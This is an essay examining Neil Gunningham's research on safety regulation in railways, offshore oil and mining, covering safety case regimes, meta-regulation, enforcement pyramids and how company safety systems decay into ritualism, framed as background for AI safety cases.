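# Neil Gunningham on safety regulation in hazardous industries, and what it implies for AI safety cases

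## Gunningham's work and the kinds of safety standard he distinguishes

Neil Gunningham is a scholar of regulation at the Australian National University (ANU) who studies how law can make dangerous industries safer. His safety research covers mines, railways, chemical plants and similar workplaces, where the company usually knows far more about the hazards than the inspector. He mainly argues that governments should require these companies to build and run their own systems for controlling risk, and should then check rigorously that the systems work. Proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems now borrow one of the tools he recommends, the safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an operation or system is safe enough in a stated setting. Because Gunningham's safety research concerns physical industries, any lesson for AI is an inference from it.

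Gunningham took degrees in law and criminology at Sheffield University and a doctorate at ANU. An undated ANU profile, *Emeritus Professor Neil Gunningham*, lists him in the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet), an interdisciplinary centre for research on regulation now called the School of Regulation and Global Governance. RegNet housed the National Research Centre for Occupational Health and Safety Regulation, where Gunningham was director and is later listed as co-director. He has since moved towards climate policy, and King's College London's *Professor Neil Gunningham* describes research on what financial markets can do about climate change.

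He wrote much of his safety work with colleagues. He wrote the main book, *Regulating Workplace Safety* (1999), with the legal scholar Richard Johnstone. He and Elizabeth Bluff, a researcher at the same centre, compared types of legal standard in a chapter, *Principle, Process, Performance or What* (2004). With Darren Sinclair he did fieldwork in mining and wrote a paper on where company-run safety systems fail. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *New OHS research on the limits of management based regulation* (2009) brought that paper to the attention of safety practitioners.

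Gunningham states his position most clearly in *Best Practice Rail Safety Regulation* (2004), a working paper that followed two serious rail accidents in New South Wales, at Glenbrook and Waterfall. The paper synthesizes earlier research by him and others and includes no new fieldwork.

### The Robens report and general duties

Australia modelled its modern workplace safety law on Britain's. In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. In *Safety and Health at Work*, Robens and colleagues (1972) counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and concluded that the most basic defect was "too much law". Some of it was long obsolete, such as the 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand. New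 factory regulations took an average of five years to get from first draft to final form, and one set took fifteen.

The committee's deeper complaint was that so many rules had taught employers and workers to treat safety as the inspector's business. It also doubted that more rules would address the causes of most accidents. Factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months and could trace only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to a clear breach of regulations.

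The committee proposed a single act that would open with general duties. A general duty is a broad legal obligation to keep people safe, usually so far as is reasonably practicable. The committee wanted the employer's duty to cover premises, equipment, working methods, training and supervision. Regulations under the act would state objectives wherever possible, and codes of practice, which are much easier to revise, would describe how to meet them. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and Australian workplace safety acts followed the same model.

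The Trades Union Congress at first rejected the idea that a general duty could replace specific requirements (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*). Some readers also thought the committee was trying to blame the injured when it diagnosed "apathy". The committee's report also contains a good argument for keeping some detailed rules. After Britain introduced regulations for power presses in 1965, reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not prove that the regulations caused the fall, but it thought the figures were hard to dismiss.

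In *Integrating Management Systems and Occupational Health and Safety Regulation*, Gunningham (1999) calls the Robens reforms a major advance that had since fallen well short of best practice. He argued that governments could not keep adding specific prescriptions, but that firms would still need some legal coercion before they adopted anything better. Railways were further behind. The Robens committee's terms of reference excluded transport workers engaged in transport operations, and in Australia the general duties that entered workplace law in the 1980s mostly bypassed rail safety law. In 2004 many rail regulators still lacked the principle of general duties, which had applied to other Australian employers for twenty years.

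### Three standards for one hazard

A prescriptive standard specifies exactly what safety measure to take. Gunningham's example is "stop at the red light", a rule meant to prevent one train from running into another. The driver has almost nothing to interpret, and an inspector can easily recognise a breach.

A performance standard sets the result and leaves the means to the company. Gunningham's example is that a train must be able to stop within 500 metres. The operator may achieve this with better brakes, lower speeds or lighter loads. Rulebooks often combine the two kinds of standard. *Minding the Gap* describes a rail manual that requires a set proportion of a train's brakes to be working and the train to be able to stop within a certain distance.

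Management-based regulation, which Gunningham also calls systems-based or process-based, requires a company to plan and run its own system for controlling risk. He gives no one-line rail example, but under his description a rail operator would have to work out how two trains could come to occupy the same stretch of track, judge how likely and how serious each route to a collision is, choose controls, make named people responsible for them, measure whether they work, and revise them when they do not. This process would probably lead the operator to adopt red signals and good brakes, but the law requires the process itself. The company's organised arrangements for carrying it out are its safety management system.

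A broken signal shows how these standards differ. The red-light rule makes the driver stop but doesn't specify when it is safe to move again. A train can meet the 500-metre standard even if its driver doesn't know that another train is standing around the next bend. A decent safety management system should have planned for failed signals, including who talks to whom before any train proceeds.

General duties are somewhat hard to place in this scheme. The rail paper classes them as performance standards, broadly defined, because they also set a goal and leave the means open. Bluff and Gunningham list them as a separate type, alongside specification (prescriptive), performance and systems-based standards. The second classification seems more useful, because a duty to prevent collisions "so far as reasonably practicable" contains no number to test a train against.

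### Why he recommends a mix

Prescriptive and performance standards both set a minimum. Once a company has fitted the required device or met the required stopping distance, it has no legal reason to do better. Meeting the minimum may be a real achievement for a badly run firm, but it wastes a large and competent operator's ability to go further.

Detailed rules can also do harm. Gunningham relies here on his colleague Andrew Hopkins, who studied the Glenbrook rail accident. Hopkins concluded that the railway's eight volumes of rules discouraged workers from taking responsibility, left people fatalistic about accidents, and served mainly to allocate blame afterwards. Gunningham also cites the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had followed rules and could not understand a situation that no rule covered. These two disasters, interpreted in hindsight, show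 that extensive rules can weaken judgement, but not how often they do. Many of the industry insiders who complained to the Glenbrook inquiry about the volume of rules still wanted to keep some.

A rail company is also far better placed than its regulator to identify its own risks, so a regulator who tries to write a rule for every hazard does so with less knowledge than the company has.

Performance standards avoid part of this difficulty, but they need an outcome that someone can measure and verify, such as stopping distance. The chance of a catastrophic collision is much harder to observe because such collisions are rare. Small firms may also lack the expertise to work out how to achieve the required result. General duties are too vague to serve as the only basis for a regulatory system.

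Gunningham favours management-based regulation for complex organisations, but he acknowledges that it prescribes a process without a benchmark of acceptable compliance, and that it encourages token compliance. Victoria's rail law already required safety management systems in 2004, but a report that year by the state's Department of Infrastructure found the requirement badly underspecified, because the law did not explicitly oblige operators to show that their systems controlled the risks they had identified and set no standard for a system's quality. Gunningham calls the evidence that such systems improve safety favourable but "fragmented", and he says the benefit depends on careful design and commitment from top management.

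He therefore recommends combining the types so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. The right combination depends on the operator. Victoria's 54 accredited rail operators, for example, ranged from large commercial businesses to small heritage railways. Applying every type to every operator would overload both companies and regulators.

For large commercial operators, Gunningham would start with general duties and add a compulsory safety management system whose contents the law spells out in some detail. A systematic risk analysis, ideally in the form of a safety case, would tie that system to the operator's actual hazards. He would use performance targets where results can be measured, and prescriptive rules in a minority of situations.

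Regulation of a heritage railway would be much more traditional. The railway would also have general duties, including a duty to approach safety systematically so far as is reasonably practicable, but it would not need a formal management system. It would have to meet performance standards. To make these usable, industry codes of practice would describe one acceptable way to comply in concrete detail, and an operator could use another method if it achieved the same goal.

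This division treats size and competence as if they went together, which is convenient for railways but not obviously right in general, because a small organisation can be responsible for a large hazard. The rail paper recommends lighter requirements for small operators because they can manage less, and it has no separate prescription for a small firm whose mistakes could kill many people.

### Self-regulation and meta-regulation

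Gunningham's position depends on distinguishing self-regulation from meta-regulation. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry sets its own safety arrangements and polices them itself. Under meta-regulation, the company still designs those arrangements, but government oversees and tests how the company regulates itself and can intervene directly if the company fails. The Robens committee's call for "a more effectively self-regulating system" is easy to misread, though the committee insisted that it was not asking for a slacker one.

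Gunningham concludes that self-regulation alone protects the public only in the most exceptional circumstances, and that rail is not an exception. A major crash kills people and damages a rail company's finances and reputation, so the company has its own reasons to prevent one. But he argues that the record of preventable rail disasters suggests these reasons are not enough. He explains that record partly by bounded rationality, the idea that people have neither the knowledge nor the powers of calculation to find the best course every time. Managers attend to the core business and neglect precautions, even ones that would save money. Sometimes business goals conflict with precautions more directly, as at Glenbrook, where a culture of on-time running undermined safety.

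Gunningham's account of meta-regulation borrows from Christine Parker, who argues in *The Open Corporation* (2002) that companies should have to evaluate their own self-regulation and report the results, so that a public agency can judge whether the law's aims are being met. In his shorthand, government "risk-manages the risk management" of each enterprise.

The approaches differ in what a public inspector does. In a conventional inspection, the inspector walks the site and looks at the plant. Under meta-regulation, the inspector reads the company's written procedures, interviews people at several levels to learn whether they understand the procedures and can follow them, and then examines selected parts of the plant to check them against the documents and interviews. Under pure self-regulation, no public inspector does any of this.

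### The enforcement pyramid

An inspector who finds a bad safety system needs a way to make the company fix it. Gunningham adapts his model from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options in a pyramid. In Gunningham's version for rail, advice and persuasion form the base. Above them are administrative measures, such as improvement notices, which order a company to correct a fault, and prohibition notices, which order it to stop a dangerous activity. Criminal sanctions come next, and at the top the regulator suspends or removes the operator's accreditation, its permission to run at all. How far up the regulator goes depends on how serious the breach is and how the company responds. Gunningham also sees escalation as a way to force senior managers to consider safety when they have been thinking about other things.

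The pyramid works only if each sanction is a modest step up from the one below, and Gunningham found a serious gap in some Australian jurisdictions. Regulators had notices and on-the-spot fines near the bottom and loss of accreditation at the top, but little they could use in between. He compares loss of accreditation to a nuclear deterrent, because everyone involved knew that a regulator was most unlikely to use it. A regulator facing a grave but not hopeless case could therefore respond too weakly or make a threat that nobody believed. The Robens committee had noticed a similar weakness in Britain thirty years earlier, where prosecutions took a great deal of inspectors' time and the penalties were too small to trouble large firms.

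Gunningham would fill the gap mainly with restorative measures, which require the offender to put things right. After a serious breach, a company might have to negotiate a Safety Improvement Plan with the regulator and the people affected. The plan would publicly commit the company to specified changes in equipment or working practices, with deadlines and continued monitoring. One advantage over punishment is that witnesses speak more freely when the purpose is to find out what went wrong.

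He also suggests making senior officers personally liable, requiring chief executives to personally sign key safety commitments, and publishing league tables of operators' safety performance. His evidence for the signatures and the league tables comes from environmental regulation. The US Toxic Release Inventory, which publishes companies' emissions, pushed several major firms to improve substantially. The same pressure is less certain to work on railways, because emissions can be counted every year, while a rail operator can go a long time between disasters. Gunningham supports league tables only if there are credible performance indicators, which are hard to find for rare catastrophes.

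## What a safety case regime requires, and the argument for it

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

The safety case regime that Gunningham holds up as a model for large railways followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the 13-month public inquiry, and his 1990 report made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

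Gunningham traces Cullen's proposal to two earlier sources: Norway's offshore regime and Britain's onshore rules for major hazard facilities, which are sites such as refineries that hold enough dangerous material to cause a major accident. Cullen wanted each operator to carry out a formal safety assessment, which would identify and assess the installation's hazards from design to decommissioning. The safety case would document those hazards and the management system for dealing with them.

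He did not think a safety case was enough by itself. He also wanted regulations that set goals for matters such as escape and fire protection, non-binding guidance on how to meet those goals, some detailed rules, and a real role for the workforce. Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992.

### How a regime works, step by step

Australia's offshore oil and gas industry works under a similar regime. *The safety case in context* (2022), a guide from the national regulator, NOPSEMA, explains what an operator must do.

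The operator first identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident event, meaning one that could kill several people at or near the facility. It must document specific scenarios, including how much oil or gas each section of the plant holds and how a failure in one section could spread to others. The later steps depend on this one, because nobody will control a hazard that the operator has missed.

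The operator then assesses the risk of each accident by working out how likely it is and how serious it would be. Cullen recommended several techniques for this. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if, say, pressure rose above the intended level. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Quantitative risk assessment expresses the results as numbers.

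The operator then chooses controls. Some are technical, such as a relief valve, and others are procedures that people must follow. Controls that prevent an accident take priority over controls that limit the damage. Each control also needs a performance standard, which might specify how reliable a fire pump must be and whether it must be able to survive a fire. The crew should keep the control up to that standard through routine testing and maintenance.

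The written safety case an operator submits to NOPSEMA describes the facility, the safety assessment and the safety management system. The operator must also satisfy NOPSEMA that workers participated effectively in preparing it. For a new facility or a significant change, NOPSEMA can ask for a written statement from an independent validator about the plant and equipment.

NOPSEMA accepts the case if it suits the facility and contains what the regulations require, and otherwise rejects it. Once NOPSEMA accepts the case, the regulations forbid anyone to do work at the facility contrary to it, so the company's own commitments become enforceable.

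Inspectors then audit the facility against the case. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, suggests they use bowtie diagrams, which put an accident in the middle, its possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls in between. Inspectors can pick controls from the diagram and check whether they work on site.

Finally, the operator must revise the case when the facility or its operations change. Regimes differ in how much of the case the regulator can then reopen. In Britain, according to Thompson and Taylor, acceptance lasts for the life of an offshore installation, and after accepting the case the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow it.

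### How low is "reasonably practicable"?

An operator has to show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). NOPSEMA explains this as adding suitable controls until the cost, difficulty or other drawbacks of the next one outweigh its benefit. Hopkins describes the leading legal interpretation, which is stricter and requires the operator to take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

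Suppose, for example, that a fire wall would halve a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Over 20 years the wall would save half a life on average (50 × 0.0005 × 20). If an analyst values a life at $10 million, the wall is worth $5 million. If it cost $6 million, a company that simply balanced costs and benefits could refuse to build it, but the gross disproportion test would probably require the company to build it.

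The British regulator championed this kind of cost-benefit analysis when offshore safety cases began. Hopkins thinks the objections to it are insurmountable. Economists' estimates of the value of a life vary with a country's level of development, and one set from around 2000 put the value in Japan at least 17 times higher than in Taiwan. By that reasoning, a multinational company could spend far less on the safety of a gas pipeline in a poor country than on the same pipeline in a rich one.

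The regulator has since come to rely less on the method and more on good industry practice. This is much easier to apply, but it works only if the industry has established practices good enough to copy.

Hopkins also argues that an ALARP duty prevents companies from escaping on technicalities. After the Texas City refinery disaster, US safety officials proposed $87 million in new fines against BP, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry performance standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Under an ALARP duty, Hopkins says, the question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. This would have helped the officials, though perhaps less than he suggests, because if most refineries did fall short, BP could have used that to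 argue about what good industry practice was.

### The argument in the rail paper

Gunningham's 2004 case for applying this model to large railways runs roughly as follows:

1. Detailed rules cannot cover everything that can go wrong in a complex operation.
2. The operator knows more about its risks than the regulator does, and is better able to manage them.
3. The operator's own interest in avoiding a disaster is not enough to make it take proper care.
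4. Therefore the operator should have to make a case for its safety, and government should test that case and be ready to intervene if the operator fails.

Gunningham draws much of his evidence about rules and self-interest from the Glenbrook accident. He adds that most accidents involve some failure of organisation or management, which a rule about equipment is unlikely to fix, and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's estimate that 80 to 90 percent of failures are of this kind. But Perrow also argued that accidents are inevitable in complex operations where one failure quickly affects the next part. If he is right, even an excellent safety case cannot rule out a disaster.

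A more serious difficulty is that the company knows more than the regulator. A regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also know too little to judge a safety case. Gunningham proposes that the two sides agree on performance indicators and benchmarks at the start, in a baseline audit. The regulator can then tell the company, in effect, "you draw up a plan and we will inspect you against it."

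This is plausible, since finding a hole in an argument usually takes less knowledge than building one, though it still takes a lot. Gunningham quotes a British inspector who found enforcement harder when the law sets goals, because so much depends on judgement. He also notes that Victoria's workplace inspectors took almost a decade to move from enforcing detailed rules to enforcing general duties.

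The conclusion also depends on government doing the testing. After the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the United States required offshore operators to have safety and environmental management systems. But Hopkins quotes a report in which the head of the offshore regulator said, "We will do very few audits ourselves." The official reasoned that companies would take less responsibility if they relied on government. Gunningham's view of self-interest implies the opposite, because he thinks companies are likely to take effective action only under close scrutiny.

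### Who should check the case

Gunningham and Richard Johnstone had earlier explored a system of private auditors. The regulator would nominate an independent auditor, and the company would pay. The regulator would receive a summary and read a few full reports to check the auditors' work.

For railways, Gunningham prefers that the regulator itself approve the safety case and audit the operator. Most existing regimes worked this way, and he considers the flaws of third-party audits well documented. The rail paper refers readers to Michael Power's research on auditing instead of explaining those flaws, so this part of the argument is less developed than the rest.

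He would also consider having different people within the regulator handle approval and inspection. Officials who have approved a safety case may be reluctant to criticise how it works in practice, since that could show they were wrong to approve it. He wanted the regulator to be at arm's length from government as well as industry, because some state governments had been too close to both the regulator and the railway.

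The crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 shows how badly internal approval can fail. The air force's safety case for the aircraft did not identify the hazards that led to the crash. No outside regulator examined it, and according to Hopkins, the air force approved it internally at a "customer acceptance conference", where nobody noticed its many errors. The official review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hopkins concludes that a safety case may be worthless without independent scrutiny. One crash does not prove that an outside regulator would have found the missing hazards, but a competent one would have had less reason to overlook them.

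### What a regime needs in order to work

Hopkins describes five features of a mature safety case regime and argues that a regime needs all of them. Gunningham's conditions overlap heavily with Hopkins's, though he doesn't give them in a single list. He takes some of them from the 2004 Victorian government report on rail safety.

| | Gunningham | Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Managing hazards | A rigorous risk assessment with close links to a safety management system, whose contents the law specifies in detail | A systematic framework for identifying major hazards, choosing controls and keeping them working |
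| Making the case | The operator shows that its risks are acceptable and its system addresses them before it may operate | The operator explains its reasoning, and the regulator accepts or rejects the case |
| The regulator | Skilled in risk analysis, independent, and accountable to the public | Competent, independent and well resourced |
| Workers | Involvement at every stage, including inspections | Participation in developing the case, and consultation during site audits |
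| General duty | One part of a wider mix of standards | A duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Measuring performance | Indicators and benchmarks that both sides agree on at the start | Not a separate feature |
| Commitment | Support from top management, with graduated sanctions to encourage it | Not a separate feature |

Gunningham adds that an operator needs thorough emergency planning and procedures for reviewing the case. He also wants suppliers, emergency services and local communities to have a say.

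The demands on the regulator are probably the hardest to meet. Hopkins says that many governments have passed a safety case law and mistakenly assumed that the job was done. Inspectors have to understand how accidents happen and talk as equals to company risk managers, so governments have to pay them much more than they traditionally have.

Workers can catch some of what inspectors miss. Gunningham points out that workers face the hazards every day and have the most to lose. They can also alert the regulator when the company ignores a problem, which makes it harder for the company to win over the regulator.

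### Do safety cases make industry safer?

Gunningham thought in 2004 that safety cases had been "largely successful" at major hazard facilities. His most striking figure is a reduction of up to 70% in individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die, after the offshore oil industry adopted the regime. This figure is weak evidence because he took it from a University of Queensland discussion paper and gives no method or period for it, and because "up to" describes the best result rather than the typical one.

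He also reports contrary evidence. *Paying for the Piper* (1997), by Woolfson, Foster and Beck, criticised the British offshore safety data as unreliable. Gunningham accepted that it was "by no means clear" that Britain's offshore record had improved after Piper Alpha.

The most serious attempt Hopkins could find to measure the effect of a safety case regime was a 2006 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It examined the onshore regime that began in 1999 and found no direct evidence that the regime was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find statistically robust evidence, because such accidents are rare.

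Suppose 50 sites each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident every year. Together they have about a 61% chance of getting through a decade without one. If a safety case regime halves the risk, that chance rises to about 78%, so a decade without a major accident is likely whether or not the regime works.

Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, which is mostly favourable. Peter Wilkinson, a former safety case regulator, reported that nearly all managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought safety cases had been very successful. People who have spent years on a system may overrate it, but they also see changes in behaviour that don't show up in accident statistics.

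Victoria's experience shows those changes in more detail. On 25 September 1998, an explosion and fire at Esso's Longford gas plant killed two workers and left much of the state without gas for ten days. A royal commission recommended a safety case regime for major hazard facilities, and the state introduced one in June 2000. *Safety Case Implementation* (Cooke and Sheers, 2003) describes the regime's first three years from inside the regulator, WorkSafe Victoria.

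About 50 sites, from oil refineries to chemical warehouses, had two years to produce a safety case. WorkSafe assigned one officer to every eight sites and ran 25 days of seminars. It avoided giving specific advice on work that it would later assess, and it did not comment on drafts because exchanging comments with operators would have taken too long. Instead, its staff ran pilot assessments, reviewing a sample of an operator's unfinished case on site. To keep the final assessment independent, WorkSafe gave it to an officer who had not helped prepare the case.

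To get a licence, which lasted at most five years, an operator had to submit a complete safety case, fulfil its safety duties, fulfil its duties to consult and train people, and be able to operate safely. Assessing a large site could take 800 hours. When inspectors checked the safety cases on site, they found that engineering controls were in place, but that systems that relied on people were not working well and training had fallen behind the paperwork.

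All 42 sites that stayed in the scheme met the deadline, although WorkSafe gave about half of them a longer assessment, often because of weaknesses at warehouses and gas businesses. Many companies with good safety records found gaps that surprised them. About a tenth of the original sites reduced their stocks of dangerous material enough to leave the scheme. One chemical salvage company decided that recovering arsenic wasn't worth the expense of a safety case.

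Experts were scarce, however, and WorkSafe finished its assessment framework too late to help companies prepare, so they did not know what standard they had to reach. The paper is a regulator's account of its own work, written before the first licence cycle had ended. It gives good evidence that the regime made companies find and fix weaknesses, but it cannot show how many accidents this prevented.

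Most of Australia regulates these sites under versions of a national model law, which Victoria has not adopted. Safe Work Australia's *Review of the major hazard facilities regulations* (2022) invited evidence of problems with the model rules. SafeWork NSW, which regulates 37 such sites in New South Wales, called the rules a strong framework. DEWR, the federal employment department, passed on the defence department's concern that jurisdictions differ on how much dangerous material brings a site under the rules. Safe Work Australia's website lists the consultation but no outcome.

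A wider review of the model laws is further along. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) summarises the consultation, in which employers and unions called for properly resourced regulators, and some unions and regulators wanted regulators to be more independent. The final review came out on 19 October 2026 and recommended better compliance and enforcement, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the ACTU, Australia's main union federation.

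The main complaint in Britain is that safety cases have become a box-ticking exercise. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, the centre of Britain's offshore oil industry, describe documents of 800 pages or more that most workers never read. The number of offshore safety case regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015. A case must contain enough detail for each of the regulator's technical specialists and also cover matters such as lighting, rest rooms and lavatories, which have little to do with preventing an explosion.

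Their evidence is professional experience, and they do not measure whether longer safety cases lead to more accidents. They would keep the regime but limit the safety case to major accidents and the equipment critical to preventing them, and put the supporting detail in linked databases. They also want the safety case to describe the management system that workers actually use, instead of an idealised one written to satisfy the regulator's assessment templates.

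## Why a company's own safety system can fail

Gunningham's most detailed evidence about the gap between written safety systems and actual practice comes from Australian mines. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 mines owned by two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They spent two days at each mine and privately interviewed 151 people across the sites, about half managers and half workers. They also interviewed 12 corporate managers, including chief executives.

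Gunningham's research on these failures examined safety management systems, not safety cases. But a safety case relies on the operator's management system, so if crews ignore that system, the case describes controls that don't exist in practice.

### Same standards, different results

Minerals Inc had grown by buying existing mines. About seven years before the study, its head office introduced one set of standards for every mine because it was disappointed with the company's safety record. Each mine had to run a safety management system, which head office backed with audits, a shared database and a programme for observing how people worked. Recordable incidents then fell steadily, and some mines won industry safety awards.

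To compare the mines, Gunningham and Sinclair collected five years of company data on injuries that led to lost working time, all recordable injuries, and audit results. They combined these into a single score, weighting each year's figures from five for the latest year down to one for the oldest, so the latest year had a third of the total weight.

The worst of the five Minerals Inc mines did about twice as badly as the best, despite having the same standards and audits. The eight Coal Company mines had a similar spread, but that company had long let each mine handle safety its own way and had only just begun introducing common standards. The evidence that uniform standards can leave such a large gap therefore comes only from the five Minerals Inc mines.

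"Twice as badly" also refers to a combined score, so it doesn't mean twice as many injuries. Mines can manipulate some of the figures behind the score. But senior managers' rankings of the mines broadly agreed with the scores, especially about the best and worst mines.

### How the system broke down

Mistrust between workers and managers did the most damage. It was very high at all three low-ranked Minerals Inc mines and much lower at the two high-ranked ones. Mistrustful workers didn't report incidents because they feared punishment. Some ignored safety procedures because they thought managers had written them to protect management.

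The mining industry's long history of strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters explains part of this, but every mine shared that history. Events at particular mines seem to have mattered more. At one mine, managers tried to cut jobs and then abandoned the plan. Workers then isolated the managers they held responsible, hoping to force them out. After an event like this, workers could dismiss even a sincere safety initiative as another trick.

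The system also depended heavily on deputies, the lowest level of management underground. Crews work far from senior managers, often on night shifts, so a deputy may be the only manager they see. Most deputies had come up from the crews and still spent the whole day with them. Deputies who enforced an unpopular procedure risked losing their friends, and if they put safety ahead of production, their supervisors might humiliate them. For many deputies, the least risky choice was to do as little as possible with the safety system.

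Many middle managers thought their job was production and saw the safety system as extra paperwork. At the lower-ranked mines, they let overdue safety actions pile up, and some refused to report such actions because they thought senior managers were trying to control them. One mine manager complained that information stopped at middle management.

Many mine managers at Coal Company also mistrusted head office, doubting that it had the skill or commitment to run a common safety system. One corporate leader admitted to losing interest when reading through systems charts. Even good standards from head office would have been hard to implement at the mines.

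### The job safety cards

The most common response to all this was ritualism, which means carrying out a safety procedure without pursuing its purpose. At one mine, miners had to fill in a card analysing the hazards of their job at the start of each shift, and another whenever they changed jobs. The card is useful only if the miner looks at the workplace and thinks about what could go wrong there. Miners readily admitted that it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and fill them in beforehand.

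Suppose a miner fills in Thursday's safety check card on Sunday evening. On Wednesday night, water begins to seep from the coal face. *A Model for Best Practice Safety Regulation in the Mining Industry* (Hopkins and Wilkinson, 2005) points out that this can be an early sign that water is about to burst into the mine. The miner hands in Thursday's card, which doesn't mention the water, and starts work. An auditor who later counts the cards will find one for every shift and may conclude that the procedure is working perfectly. A missing card would have been more informative, because it would have shown that nobody had checked.

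The miners said they did this because managers had neither trained them properly nor allowed time for the cards, and because anyone who stopped to complete one would get into trouble for wasting time. Managers asked for both careful risk assessments and uninterrupted production, and filling in the cards at home let miners appear to meet both demands.

### What the best mines did differently

At one high-ranking mine, the manager spent time with the workforce, followed up complaints, and once shut the whole mine at great expense to fix a safety problem. Workers at the better mines mostly accepted a refusal if the manager had investigated their complaint and given them a straight answer.

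The best mines also gave workers more control over safety initiatives. Miners usually resist programmes in which people observe and comment on each other's behaviour, because they suspect that management wants to blame them for accidents. One mine introduced such a programme successfully by involving a respected group of miners early, and those miners came to regard it as their own. The better mines also trained their deputies more thoroughly and supported them when they made difficult decisions. A mine didn't need all of these features, but mines with more of them tended to do better.

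Head offices mostly relied on closer surveillance, performance tracking and discipline. Gunningham and Sinclair argue that this can make matters worse, because people who feel watched and distrusted put their effort into satisfying the auditor. They would keep audits, but think audits work well only where people already support the system.

This is awkward for Gunningham's wider position, because he also wants governments to test company systems rigorously. The two ideas are compatible if inspectors examine how the work is done instead of counting documents, but heavier auditing alone could improve the paperwork without making the work safer.

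### How strong is the evidence?

Gunningham and Sinclair chose the mines in consultation with the companies, to include both leaders and laggards. This was a sensible way to study how systems fail, but the results cannot show how often they fail across the industry. Gunningham and Sinclair also say they don't know whether mining, with its history of conflict, is typical of other industries.

Mistrust and poor safety are correlated, but a bad manager could cause both, or a serious accident could destroy trust. Workers described in interviews how mistrust changed what they reported and which procedures they followed, so it plausibly causes some of the harm. Under-reporting would also make mines with low trust look safer than they are, so the real gap in safety could be larger than the scores show.

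A follow-up study, *A Cluster of Mistrust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2011), covered ten coal mines in three companies. It linked mistrust to six features, including a divided workforce, mixed messages about safety and high turnover of senior managers. One mine had lost about half of its senior management team within nine months. At another, workers hid the fact that they sometimes nodded off at work, because they did not believe the company's promise not to blame people who reported such incidents.

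The follow-up adds detail but little independent confirmation. It repeats the story of the job safety cards, so it probably draws on much of the same fieldwork. It also leaves out mines with middling safety records, which makes the link between mistrust and safety look neater than it would across all mines.

In their 2009 paper, Gunningham and Sinclair respond to two other explanations of their findings. One is that the companies implemented a good idea badly. They accept that this was partly true of Coal Company, but reply that Minerals Inc had competent corporate managers, had spent heavily on a sophisticated system, and still failed at some mines. This shows that incompetence at head office can't explain everything. It is a weaker reply to the claim that the weak mines implemented the system badly, because that is close to what Gunningham and Sinclair found themselves. Their contribution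 is to explain why those mines implemented it badly and why head office could not correct the problem by issuing better standards.

The other explanation is that the system gave mines too much discretion, which suggests a return to detailed central rules. The authors reply, much as Gunningham did for railways, that central rules cannot fit every site and that the people at each site know more about it. This is a good objection to the proposed remedy, but it doesn't show that discretion was harmless. An inspector can measure the height of a guardrail whether or not anyone at the mine is trustworthy, so where a simple physical precaution is enough, a fixed rule is less vulnerable to ritualism. But detailed instructions are not always immune. The mine specified exactly when to fill in the job safety cards, and miners still defeated their purpose.

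### Why outside inspectors matter

Company audits often missed these problems. Inspectors in New South Wales told Gunningham and Sinclair that they quite often found basic breaches at mines that had just passed a corporate audit. Hopkins and Wilkinson thought a regulator could in principle save time by checking a company's own audits, but that few companies' audits were good enough for this to work.

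They therefore wanted inspectors to challenge what companies told them. If a company says it has recently tested its emergency water sprays, the inspector should ask to see them running. An inspector would probably learn more by asking a miner to explain that morning's job safety card than by checking a month of completed cards.

Hopkins and Wilkinson also describe how Britain introduced railway safety cases in 1996 but gave the inspectorate only a minimal role in approving them. A series of catastrophic accidents followed. Hopkins and Wilkinson don't claim that the weak regime caused the accidents, but it clearly failed to prevent them.

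### Advice and prosecution in New South Wales

An inspector who finds a problem still has to persuade or force the company to fix it. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, examined how the New South Wales mines inspectorate went from one of these extremes to the other. Like the other 2009 paper, this one reports 151 interviews at 13 mines, but it says the mines belonged to three companies rather than two. It adds interviews with ten inspectors and eight union officials.

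For decades the inspectorate had relied on advice and persuasion. Gunningham had studied its work at the Baryulgil asbestos mine in the 1980s and found that inspectors routinely warned managers before visits, so managers had time to clean up and hide the worst breaches. The inspectorate got on well with the companies, but it came close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In the seven years before 1996, 33 people died in the state's coal mines, and none of the deaths led to a prosecution.

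In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke into old, flooded workings and drowned. The companies had relied on a government department's inaccurate plans of the old workings, but the court held that they should have checked the plans themselves. It convicted two companies and three individuals, one of whom later won an appeal. Under pressure from the mining union, the government set up an investigations unit staffed largely by former police officers. By August 2008 the authorities had won 33 prosecutions under an enforcement policy introduced in 1999.

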